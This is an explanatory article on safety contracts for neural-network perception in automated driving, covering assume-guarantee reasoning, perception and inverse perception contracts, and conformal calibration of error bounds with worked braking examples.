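# Uncertainty in safety contracts for learned perception and prediction in automated driving

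## Safety contracts, learned perception and the error in its estimates

An automated driving system is a chain of programs that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking. A safety contract for one of these programs states an assumption about the conditions in which the program works and a guarantee about its output that must hold whenever the assumption does. Separate teams can then build and check the parts of a vehicle and prove properties of the whole car from the contracts alone.

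The method is harder to apply when one of the parts is a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. A network that estimates the distance to an obstacle is nearly always slightly wrong, and nobody can tell from its code by how much. A contract for such a network has to state how large its errors may be, how often they may exceed that size, and how good the evidence for both figures is.

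### From camera to brakes

Engineers usually divide automated driving into four stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead, standing still". Prediction extends that description a few seconds into the future. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into commands to the steering, engine and brakes. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list three stages, with no separate one for prediction, and note that machine learning can be used in each. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), self-driving vehicles and robots increasingly rely on learned representations for perception, prediction and decision making.

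Contracts are easiest to apply when the learned components come first in the processing chain. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system in which neural networks reconstruct the surroundings and a control module of well-established design acts on that reconstruction, which nobody has guaranteed to be correct.

Every claim about such a system is relative to its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. Czarnecki and Salay derive the requirements on perception from this domain. Safety engineers go through the situations the car can meet there, consider the consequences of a perception error in each, and set a limit on the uncertainty accordingly. The limit can be looser for slight roughness of the road surface, which affects only comfort, than for a large pothole, which affects safety.

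### Assumption, guarantee, refinement, composition

The standard definitions of a contract contain no probabilities. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour as one complete history of the system's variables. For a car approaching an obstacle, this history could include the true distance, the reported distance and the speed at every instant. A component is the set of behaviours it can produce. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumption and G is the set of behaviours that meet the guarantee. A component implements the contract if, in every environment that satisfies A, all the resulting behaviours lie in G. The contract places no requirements on the component in any other environment.

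Refinement makes precise when one contract can replace another. The contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if it accepts every environment that the other accepts, and if every behaviour that it permits is one that the other permits too. In symbols, with ¬A for all behaviours outside A:

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′

An estimator contract that guarantees an error of at most 1 m by day and night refines one that guarantees at most 2 m in daylight only. A supplier can therefore deliver the better estimator without anyone having to redo the proof for the car.

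Composition derives a system's contract from the contracts of its parts. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule. If one component guarantees the property P under the assumption A, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the two together guarantee P. Any assumption that no component guarantees, such as dry asphalt, remains an assumption of the whole system.

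### A car, an obstacle and 35 metres

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes grip 0.5 s after the car ought to brake, a delay that includes the wait for the next camera frame, and the car covers 10 m in that time. It then decelerates at 8 m/s², so its braking distance, the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, is 400/16 = 25 m. The car needs 35 m to stop, so the controller applies the brakes fully as soon as the reported distance is 35 m or less.

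| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimator | A stationary obstacle stands in the lane; daylight; dry road | The reported distance is never longer than the true distance |
| Brake controller | The reported distance is never longer than the true distance; the approach begins more than 35 m away; speed 20 m/s; delay at most 0.5 s; braking at 8 m/s² | The car stops without running into the obstacle |

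The proof has three steps. When the true distance falls to 35 m, the estimator's guarantee ensures that the reported distance is at most 35 m. The controller therefore brakes, and the brakes take effect within the next 10 m. This leaves at least 25 m, which is just enough to stop.

Now suppose the estimate is 2 m too long. When it reads 35 m, the obstacle is 33 m away. The car travels 10 m during the delay, which leaves 23 m for a stop that takes 25 m. It hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 8 · 23) ≈ 5.7 m/s, about 20 km/h. The controller has not broken its contract, because the guarantee applies only when the assumption is true, and here it was false. The proof would fail just as completely with an error of 2 cm, and a separate calculation is needed to show that the crash would be less severe.

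The remedy is to include the error in the contract. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) splits the output of a perception network into the true value and an error term. The safety argument then needs only a bound on the error, not a model of how the network works. In the example, the estimator now guarantees that the reported distance exceeds the true one by at most 2 m, and the controller assumes the same bound and brakes at 37 m. Quanta Magazine compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 mph can stay 5 mph below the limit. The safety argument now depends on the 2 m bound, so somebody has to show that the bound holds.

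### Why a network comes without a specification

Manufacturers often supply such a figure for conventional parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of an emergency braking system much like the one above, with three distance sensors. The radar has a guaranteed error bound if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser has one if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera, which uses a neural network, has no guaranteed bound, though its designers expect it to work well in practice.

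The missing bound is hard to derive from a specification of the network, in the way that programmers check ordinary software, because "detect every pedestrian" is hard to write as a formula over pixels. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) show this in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that description excludes a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is behind a parked van. A necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet tall, also admits most other things on a pavement. Even the first description is not a formula over pixels, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define over an array of colour values as "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

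The inputs are no easier to specify. Păsăreanu and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. Nearly all of them are meaningless, and *CAMUS* (2019) points out that nobody can describe the meaningful ones. A faultless method for finding the number and positions of pedestrians from the pixels would already solve the original problem.

The training data cannot replace the specification either, because a training set covers only the cases it contains, while a specification covers a possibly infinite set. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends methods for verification and testing. Salay and Czarnecki also estimated that about half of these methods cannot be used without a specification, even if engineers can understand the component's inner workings.

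Researchers have tried several ways around the gap. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that computes the next waypoint from camera images, and trained an extra part of the network to recognise whether an image satisfies the assumption. The assumption can then be used in a formal proof, but the part that recognises it is itself learned. *VERIFAI* (2019), which calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible", leaves perception unspecified and tests whether the car as a whole behaves safely.

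The braking contract's guarantee instead compares the reported distance with the true distance, without referring to pixels. Perception contracts, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses in their current form, generalise this by assigning to each true state the set of outputs that are harmless there. Nobody can check the guarantee by examining the network, because the true distance is not among its inputs. Someone has to drive, record the reported distances, measure the true distances by other means and compare the two. This shows how often the error stayed within 2 m in the recorded data, but getting from there to "never more than 2 m" requires statistical inference rather than logical deduction.

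Few of the assumptions in published safety proofs concern perception. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Only 8.5% of the labels they assigned to the assumptions concerned sensing or perception, and assumptions about the properties of neural networks were rare even where the system contained one. Uncertainty mostly appeared as a fixed worst-case bound, and Li and colleagues object that a reader cannot tell from such a bound how likely it is to hold.

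### Random error and ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain for two different reasons. The first is called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the car stands exactly 40 m from a wall and the estimator reports 39.6, 40.3, 40.1 and 39.8 m in four successive frames. The scatter comes from sensor noise. With a million more frames, we could measure the width of the scatter more precisely, but the scatter would not get any narrower. The standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) also uses, is a coin toss.

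Suppose the recorded drives contain 50,000 frames with ordinary cars ahead and three with an overturned lorry. The estimator did well on all three, but three frames are too few to show much about how it would do on a fourth. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) describe the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system confused the white side of a trailer with the bright sky. They suggest that the crash might have been prevented if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that output.

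Kendall and Gal estimate both kinds with one network. The network outputs an estimate ŷ and also a variance σ² for the noise that it expects in this particular image. They run it T times on the same image, each time with a different random part of its connections switched off, and add two terms:

total variance ≈ variance of the T estimates ŷ + average of the T noise variances σ²

The first term is large when the runs disagree, which indicates a lack of knowledge. The second term is large for a featureless wall, because its distance is hard to judge from a picture however many walls the training data contained.

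The source of a 2 m error matters to whoever writes the contract because the remedies differ, even though it may be irrelevant to whether the car should brake. If the error is random, the writer can widen the bound or specify a better sensor. If it comes from ignorance, the writer can call for more data or narrow the assumption to exclude overturned lorries, in which case the car needs some other protection from them.

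The division between randomness and ignorance is not clean, because more data does not always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some ignorance survives any amount of data of the kind met in use, yet disappears with a single observation of another kind. For example, if engineers take their "true" distances from a laser scanner with a constant offset of 1 m, no number of further drives will reveal the offset, but one check with a tape measure will. The uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that an unnoticed bias in the model leads common methods to overstate the random part and understate the ignorance. For a safety contract, this error is in the unsafe direction, because the network then looks best informed where it may be systematically wrong. A network's own uncertainty figure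 can be a useful signal, but it cannot serve as the evidence for the contract.

### Coverage and confidence

That evidence has to come from tests, which involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Coverage is the probability that the error bound contains the true value. If the estimator's error stays within 2 m in 99% of frames in the long run, the 2 m bound has a coverage of 99%. Coverage depends on the estimator and the roads on which it runs, and nobody knows its exact value.

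The confidence in a coverage claim depends on how likely an estimator with lower coverage would be to pass the same test. Suppose an engineer picks 100 frames independently at random from the design domain, measures the true distances and finds no error above 2 m. She can claim a coverage of at least 97% with 95% confidence, because an estimator with a coverage of 97% would pass this test with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5%, and one with lower coverage would pass even less often. She can't claim 99% with the same confidence, because an estimator with a coverage of 98% would pass more than 13% of the time. To claim 99%, she needs 299 frames without a failure.

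Coverage and confidence can vary independently. A large test can establish with near certainty that coverage is only 60%. A confidence of 95% accounts only for random sampling error, not for frames drawn from the wrong roads or for the scanner's offset.

### How uncertainty entered the contract

Contract-based design for physical systems goes back to about 2008. The early contracts for driving covered how cars behave on the road. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) pairs a car's assumptions about the behaviour of others with a ranked set of rules for its own. *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design* (Cai, 2021) proves that cars never collide if all of them follow a common protocol. In the 2019 framework, each car consults an "oracle" that predicts which rules an action would satisfy. Phan-Minh and colleagues expected future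 technology to approximate the oracle well enough, so the framework does not account for errors in the oracle's predictions.

A year earlier, Păsăreanu and colleagues had focused on the network. In their example, a car must stop within 3 s when a traffic light turns red. The controller's contract covers the step from the network labelling the light red to the car standing still. For the network, they proposed many small contracts, each stating that every input within a radius r of a known example receives the same label as that example. A solver can check such a claim. They proved 177 regions safe on a drone collision-avoidance network that takes five numbers as input and uses no camera. For 52 of those regions, the proof ruled out only particular wrong labels.

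They added that, for noisy images and limited training data, the contracts may have to include "Bayesian estimates of uncertainty", which treat the network's weights as unknown and update a probability distribution over them from data. The guarantee would then require both the right label and an uncertainty below some threshold. They did not test the idea, and a threshold on the network's own uncertainty estimate does not establish how often the label is wrong when the estimate is below the threshold.

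Later contracts are meant to close that gap by counting successes and failures. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), for instance, records separately how well a component has performed and how much of the verdict remains undecided for lack of data. For a yes-or-no guarantee with the paper's usual setting, the undecided share is 2/(n + 2) after n observations. Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a car to keep a minimum distance in at least y% of cases with confidence z. Applied to the distance estimator, that requirement gives a guarantee with three numbers. For a stationary obstacle in the lane, in daylight and on a dry road, the reported distance exceeds the true distance by at most 2 m (the bound) in at least 99% of frames (the coverage), and an estimator with coverage below 99% would have passed the test behind this claim less than 5% of the time (a confidence of 95%).

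The size sets the controller's threshold at 37 m. The coverage limits how often a frame may contain an error too large for that threshold, and the coverage and confidence together determine that the test needs 299 clean frames. With a given set of data, engineers can improve one of the three only by weakening another. Conformal prediction is one method for balancing them. Once someone has chosen the coverage, it computes the size from the errors on labelled data. The controller's proof also changes, because its assumption now holds in most frames rather than all. Combining such probabilities along the chain is a separate problem, and multiplying them is correct only under conditions that rarely hold in a car.

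## Error bounds written as sets of possible values

An error limit of 2 m at every distance is stricter than braking requires. When the obstacle is 200 m away, a reading of 150 m or 250 m makes no difference to the car, but at 35 m, a reading of 38 m delays braking past the last safe moment. A perception contract therefore gives each true state its own set of acceptable outputs. The idea comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) used such sets to check a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives along rows of corn.

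### Conformance and correctness

The definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* starts from a safe region R. Every state in R is safe, and from each of them some command keeps the car in R. For the braking car, R contains every combination of speed and distance at which the car can still stop in time. A perception contract is then a map M from true states to sets of outputs that meets two conditions:

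Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every state x in R and every environment e in E

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every state x in R and every output y in M(x)

The perception network is h, and E is the range of weather and light the contract is meant to cover. The controller g turns an output into a command, and f gives the car's next state. If a car starts in the safe region R, conformance guarantees that the network's output is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is also in R. The same holds at every later step, so the car never leaves R.

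In the braking example, let M(d) = [d − 2, d + 2], and let the controller brake at any reading of 37 m or less. When the true distance is 35 m, the permitted readings run from 33 to 37 m, and all of them trigger the brakes. At shorter distances the largest permitted reading is lower still, so the controller keeps braking. At 38 m the permitted readings run from 36 to 40 m, and only some of them trigger the brakes, but the car still has room to stop, so either response is safe. The car stops between 0 and 4 m short of the obstacle. The contract is therefore correct, and conformance depends only on the network. This means one engineer can check correctness without having seen the network, while another checks conformance without knowing anything about the brakes.

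The lower limit, d − 2, keeps the car from braking too early but adds nothing to safety here. The widest correct map would permit any reading when the true distance is more than 35 m, and any reading up to 37 m when it is 35 m or less. Other researchers derive such widest sets from the system's requirements alone, whereas Mitra's group fits its sets to a particular network.

Enlarging the set makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder, because the controller must handle every value in the set. Suppose that errors in fog reach 3 m. Conformance now requires M(35) to include 38 m, but the controller does not brake at that reading, so correctness fails. Shrinking the set restores correctness but loses conformance. No map satisfies both conditions, so no perception contract exists for this network and controller in fog. The engineers can raise the braking threshold to 38 m, improve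 the network, or remove fog from E.

A contract may also fail to exist for a car that would be safe, because correctness has to hold even if the output jumps from one end of M(x) to the other between frames. Real errors in the same bank of fog are likely to be similar from frame to frame, but the sets do not represent this similarity.

### Fitting the sets to a network

Hsieh and colleagues built their map for a car that steers by camera. A network finds the lane markings, other software calculates the car's heading and distance from the lane centre from them, and a standard steering rule uses those two values to steer. They divided the possible states into pieces and fitted a linear function in each piece that predicts the network's average output from the true value (a piecewise affine map). Each set is centred on this prediction, so if a distance estimator read 1 m short on average, the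 sets would be centred on d − 1 instead of the true distance d. To size each set, they used program analysis tools to search for the largest set around that centre for which the controller still keeps the car in its lane.

This procedure makes the map correct by construction, but whether the network conforms to it has to be measured. In simulated scenes with varying roads and light, more than 90% of the outputs could fall inside the sets, but only under some conditions and with finer pieces and a narrower range of environments. In other parts of the state space, the safe sets matched the network poorly. Hsieh and colleagues attributed this to their strong requirement, which every step has to preserve. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and reported that the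 resulting contracts also held up well on test images recorded while the systems were running.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) reverse this order in *Refining Perception Contracts*. They first fit sets that contain a chosen share of the outputs and then check whether the controller is safe for every estimate in those sets. Each set is a ball whose centre comes from regression on labelled data. A second regression gives the radius, which may vary with the state. An algorithm then computes every state that the vehicle could reach if its estimates lay anywhere in these balls. If all those states meet the safety requirement, the search ends. If some do not, the algorithm splits the set of starting states in two, drops from E environments in which the estimates lie far from the truth, fits new sets to the remaining data and tries again. It always keeps one nominal environment. If at some moment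 none of the reachable states meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the starting states and the environments as a counterexample.

The test case was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point and 120 m up. A network locates known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to find the aircraft's position. Scene brightness and sun angle could vary. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm returned a contract whose sets contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs, along with the range of lighting conditions for which the contract is correct. All 30 simulated landings within this range met the requirement, while eight of the ten outside it did not.

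The excluded conditions included most settings with very dim or very bright ambient light, as well as a patch with nearly normal brightness in which glare from the sun washed out the runway. Some dim settings remained because the sun made up for the missing light. An operational design domain written as "daylight" would miss both cases. A second test, with a simulated drone flying through a series of gates in varying fog and light, took 23 refinements. All 20 flights inside the remaining range of conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed.

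These results are more informative about the algorithm's choice of conditions than about the proof. The proof assumes that every output lies in its set, but the target was for 90% of outputs to do so for the aircraft and only 70% for the drone, because the drone's perception was so sensitive. In one of the 30 safe landings, the aircraft left the set of states that the algorithm had computed as reachable, so the theorem did not cover that flight.

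### Contracts for settling down

Staying in R is a weak requirement for some tasks, since a car can weave from one edge of its lane to the other without leaving it. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the correctness condition with a stability condition. It uses a Lyapunov function V(x), which measures how far the system is from where it should be. If V falls fast enough whenever the system is outside a target region, the system ends up in that region. A Lyapunov perception contract is a map M that meets two conditions. The network conforms to M, and whenever the system is outside the target region, V falls whichever output in M(x) the controller receives.

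Suppose a car is a distance s to the left of the lane centre, with negative s meaning to the right. The network's estimate ŝ has an error of at most 0.2 m, so M(s) = [s − 0.2, s + 0.2]. The controller moves the car sideways at a velocity of −kŝ, with k > 0, so V = s²/2 changes at a rate of −k·s·ŝ. When the car is more than 0.2 m from the centre, ŝ has the same sign as s, so V falls and the car moves inwards. Within 0.2 m, ŝ may have the wrong sign, and V can rise. The car therefore settles into a strip 0.4 m wide, and no proof based on this M can establish a narrower one.

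Li, Ji and colleagues applied the method to automated landing, with a tolerance of 3.6 m around the reference path. Their algorithm divides the states into small cells, computes an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each, and narrows the range of environments until that limit is negative everywhere outside the target. The pictures came from a simulator with varying light and sun angle, and from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. For both sources, the algorithm returned a contract and a range of conditions in which the aircraft is stable if the network conforms to the contract. Sampling supports conformance only for a chosen share of outputs, as in the earlier landing study.

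### From a reading back to the true state

A car on the road cannot look up M(d), because it would need to know d, and d is what the network is there to estimate. It has only the reading. What it can use is the preimage of M, which collects all the true states that could have produced a given reading r:

M⁻¹(r) = {d : r ∈ M(d)}

For a reading of 37 m and M(d) = [d − 2, d + 2], the possible true distances are those with d − 2 ≤ 37 ≤ d + 2, which gives [35, 39]. If the network conforms, a reading taken at distance d lies in M(d) by definition, so the true distance is always in this set.

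The inverse set need not be centred on the reading. If errors grow with distance, as in M(d) = [0.9d, 1.1d], a reading of 37 m means a true distance between 37/1.1 ≈ 33.6 m and 37/0.9 ≈ 41.1 m. The set extends 4.1 m above the reading but only 3.4 m below it.

The car can then act on the worst case by giving the controller the riskiest state in M⁻¹(r) instead of the reading. At a reading of 37 m, the riskiest distance is 35 m, so the controller brakes at its original threshold of 35 m. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 37 m, without changing the controller.

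When the state has more than one quantity, "riskiest" needs a definition. Miao, Darir and Mitra, who proposed this correction in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a function J that assigns a risk to each state. They require that any command that keeps the car in R from one state also does so from every less risky state, which is a strong condition. They prove that the corrected car never leaves R if J meets this condition and the network conforms. The condition is plausible for distance to an obstacle, because braking that is hard enough at 35 m is also hard enough at 39 m. It is doubtful for position in the lane, because steering right helps a car near the left edge but endangers one near the right edge. The condition can therefore fail when the inverse set includes positions near both edges.

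### Correcting a cruise controller

The correction was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that keeps its lane and follows another car at a safe distance. One network, YOLO, finds the car in front, and another, LaneNet, finds the lane. Together with a depth camera, they measure the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane centre and the heading. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads (a left curve, a right curve and a straight), six kinds of weather and three controllers that differed only in how they steer.

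Miao and colleagues estimated the preimage with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, rather than computing it from a map M. They trained the network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from about three hours of simulated driving. For each new reading, the car queries the network repeatedly, and the different outputs make up the set of possible states.

With true values in place of the readings, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the real networks, it completed only nine safely, all under clear skies. In each of the other 45 scenarios, which had rain and fog, it either hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73%) safe, and the original nine remained safe.

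In the recovered scenarios, the car took only 2.8% longer on average than it did with perfect perception. A comparison with uncorrected perception would mean little, because those runs ended in failure. Delays in individual scenarios ranged from 1.0% to 5.2% and were about as large under clear skies as in fog. The inverse map receives only the reading, not the weather, so it cannot directly become less conservative when skies are clear.

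Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had fallen outside the inverse set in each of them. Conformance had failed, so the theorem did not apply. These misses are surely part of the explanation but cannot be all of it, because they almost certainly occurred in the 33 recovered scenarios as well. On scenarios outside the training data, the true state lay in the set for only 91.2% of readings, and a drive contains many readings. The failures also varied sharply by steering method, with nine under the first, three under the second and none under the third, although all three used the same perception networks and inverse map. Some steering methods evidently tolerate a missed state better than others, and the doubtful risk condition for lane position may also have contributed.

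### Learning the inverse set directly

If the car only uses the inverse set, engineers can also skip M and learn that set directly. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) defines an inverse perception contract as a map from the vehicle's own state and the perceived value to a set that should contain the true value with high probability. The definition has no correctness condition, so the controller's designer has to make sure that this guarantee is enough for safety.

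Their sets are ellipsoids, and a small neural network computes the centre and shape of each one. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value and ellipsoids that are large. Without the size penalty, the network could avoid misses by making every ellipsoid too large to be useful.

In the experiment, a real quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm deep and 5 cm high. Most of the error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronised, so a picture could belong to a slightly earlier position. The quadcopter measured the pad's position, computed the ellipsoid and landed only if the ellipsoid fitted into the box. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten runs, whereas a version that treated every measurement as almost exact failed in nine. There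 is no proof that the ellipsoid shrinks as the quadcopter approaches, so the method does not guarantee that the quadcopter will ever land.

Sun and colleagues also changed the camera's buffer, which makes the pictures arrive later than they did in the training data. The share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose as follows:

| Camera buffer (1 in training) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
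| Ellipsoids that miss the true position | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

They correctly read the increase as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight. It also means that changing one software setting, with the same camera and the same room, multiplied the miss rate by almost 60. The first figure is a little uncertain, because they describe a test of about 300 measurements for each setting, and a single miss in 300 would already be 0.33%.

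A single ellipsoid suits an error that scatters around one point, but it is a poor fit when the possible values form separate clusters. For example, distant tail lights may belong to a car in this lane or the next, and an ellipsoid that contains both positions also contains the space between them. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) uses a union of several ellipsoids instead. Its network outputs a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, and each component contributes the ellipsoid that would hold 95% of its probability. The training penalises missed obstacle points and ellipsoids that cover free floor.

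The test used a simulated indoor robot driving around furniture. In the scene with an L-shaped sofa and a chair, the ellipsoids covered at least 95% of the obstacle points in 98.3% of time steps, compared with 90.9% for a single ellipsoid and 97.3% for two. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 44 of 50 runs, compared with 38 for a single ellipsoid and 35 for two. With two sofas, it succeeded in 45 runs, compared with 37 and 43, though a gap of two runs in 50 could easily be chance. The best version still failed in at least one run in ten, although it covered more than 99% of the obstacle points on average. Some of these failures may not have been crashes, because a run also counted as a failure if the robot needed more than 500 steps.

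Du and colleagues treat each run as the independent unit because successive frames in a run resemble each other. Their statistical guarantee bounds the average share of missed points over runs of the same kind, and that average can stay within the bound even if a single run contains a long miss.

### Checking "every output" with a sample

The main objection to all these contracts is that their safety proofs depend on conformance, which must hold for every output but can be checked only on samples. A program can prove correctness for every output in M(x), but a single output outside M(x) invalidates the safety proof.

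Mitra's group does not dispute this. Hsieh and colleagues said at the outset that they would offer statistical evidence of conformance rather than try to prove it. In the journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues argue that fully formal verification of perception will probably remain difficult for the foreseeable future, while safety-critical systems already use perception networks. Miao and colleagues add that any method of building the set from data will face the same problem.

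The reply is fair but incomplete. A tester needs a contract to judge whether a reading of 36.4 m is right or wrong. The network's output for each labelled image can then be checked against the contract, and the failures show under which conditions the network is unreliable. Hsieh and colleagues also expect a physical system to tolerate an occasional wrong output because a car moves little between two frames. The experiments support this, but the contracts do not allow for it. The proofs require every output to conform, so they do not cover a car whose network conforms 92% of the time.

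That percentage also depends on how the samples are drawn. In the landing study, 92.4% of the outputs conformed when Li and colleagues drew states and lighting at random from the whole range, and 98.6% conformed along simulated flights. For the drone, the figures were 72.4% and 93.6%. The quadcopter's camera buffer, however, lowered the figure, and Li and colleagues state that their guarantees make sense only if deployment draws from the same distribution as the data.

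Their confidence calculation also has a flaw. They calculate that they need about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% sure that the true share of conforming outputs is at most one percentage point below the measured share, and they used 40,000. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a set fixed before the samples are drawn. Their algorithm fits the set to the same samples it uses to count successes, and refits it after every refinement. The measured share is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, though the effect may be small with so many samples and such simply shaped sets.

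Sun and colleagues add a term to their bound to account for the fitting, but it is large. The term is 12(L/α)√(p/N), where p is the number of weights in the network, N the number of samples, L a measure of how strongly the result reacts to changes in the weights, and α a setting of the training. With roughly 11,000 weights and 5,000 samples, the square root is about 1.5. Unless L/α is below about 0.06, the bound on the miss rate exceeds 100% and is uninformative. An easier way to get a reliable figure is to hold out some labelled images, fit the set without them, and then count how often it contains the true value for those images.

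## Calibrating an error bound on data

With held-out images, an engineer can count how many errors exceed a given bound. She can also choose what share of errors may exceed the bound, then calculate the bound from the data. Split conformal prediction does the second with a single sorted list of errors. The method dates from 2002, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) relates it to the "tolerance regions" that Wilks described in 1941.

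### From 999 errors to one number

Take the distance estimator from the braking example and freeze its weights. The engineer accepts a miss rate α of 1% and proceeds as follows:

1. She chooses an error score, a number that is larger for worse estimates. Only readings that are too long delay the brakes, so she uses the reported distance minus the true distance.
2. She computes the score on n labelled frames that played no part in training, the calibration set. Here n = 999.
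3. She sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 frames this is 1,000 · 0.99 = 990.
4. She uses the 990th smallest score as the bound. If it is 2 m, the contract states that the reported distance exceeds the true one by at most 2 m in 99% of frames.

The proof relies only on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration frames and the new frame does not change their joint probability. The new frame's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. It is within the bound exactly when it is among the 990 smallest, so the probability is 990/1,000, or 99%. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

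The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new frame. With 100 calibration frames and a target of 99% coverage, the formula gives the 100th smallest error. The 99th smallest would cover a new frame with a probability of only 99/101, or 98.0%.

The argument holds even for an inaccurate network. A network that guessed distances at random would also reach 99% coverage, but with a bound so wide that the car would brake for obstacles hundreds of metres away. For a given network, the bound is not overly cautious either. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

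Exchangeability is easy to lose, though. Training frames aren't exchangeable with new ones, because the network has adapted to them and its errors on them are too small. The guarantee also fails if the engineer compares two networks on the calibration set, keeps the better one and computes its bound from the same errors, because the choice favours the network that happened to have smaller errors on those frames. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise. She needs separate data for the choice. Frames from only a few recorded drives are also doubtful, because they resemble one another more than they resemble frames from a new drive.

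### The luck of the draw

The 99% is an average over both the new frame and the calibration set. If an engineer repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with 999 new calibration frames and one test frame, the bound would hold in 99% of the repetitions. In practice she draws one calibration set, computes one bound and installs it in every car. That bound's coverage may be above or below 99%.

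How far it strays is known exactly if the frames are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous. The coverage of the k-th smallest of n scores then follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with the parameters k and n + 1 − k. For the example this is Beta(990, 10). Its mean is 0.99, and its standard deviation is

√(0.99 · 0.01 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0031

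or about 0.3 percentage points. That sounds harmless until one expresses it in misses, where the expected rate is only 1%. About 46% of calibration sets give a bound with a coverage below 99%, and one in twenty gives less than 98.4%, which means over half as many misses again as the contract allows. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a draw that ends up well below the target a "bad calibration event". The usual guarantee controls the mean of the Beta distribution and leaves its lower tail alone.

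The Beta distribution doesn't depend on the network or on how the errors are distributed. The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it can treat them as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The k-th smallest of n such numbers has this Beta distribution.

### A bound that comes with a confidence

A contract needs a statement about the bound in the car, with a stated confidence. To get one, the engineer takes a score slightly further up the list. If the true coverage of the k-th smallest score is below 99%, then at most n − k of the n calibration frames exceeded a limit that more than 1% of frames exceed in the long run. The probability of this is at most

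P(at most n − k misses in n frames, each with a miss probability of 1%)

For n = 999 and k = 990, the probability that coverage is below 99% is the 46% given above. It falls to 6.6% for k = 994 and 2.9% for k = 995. The 995th smallest error therefore has a coverage of at least 99% with a confidence of about 97%. Using it instead of the 990th may raise the bound considerably if the largest errors are widely spaced.

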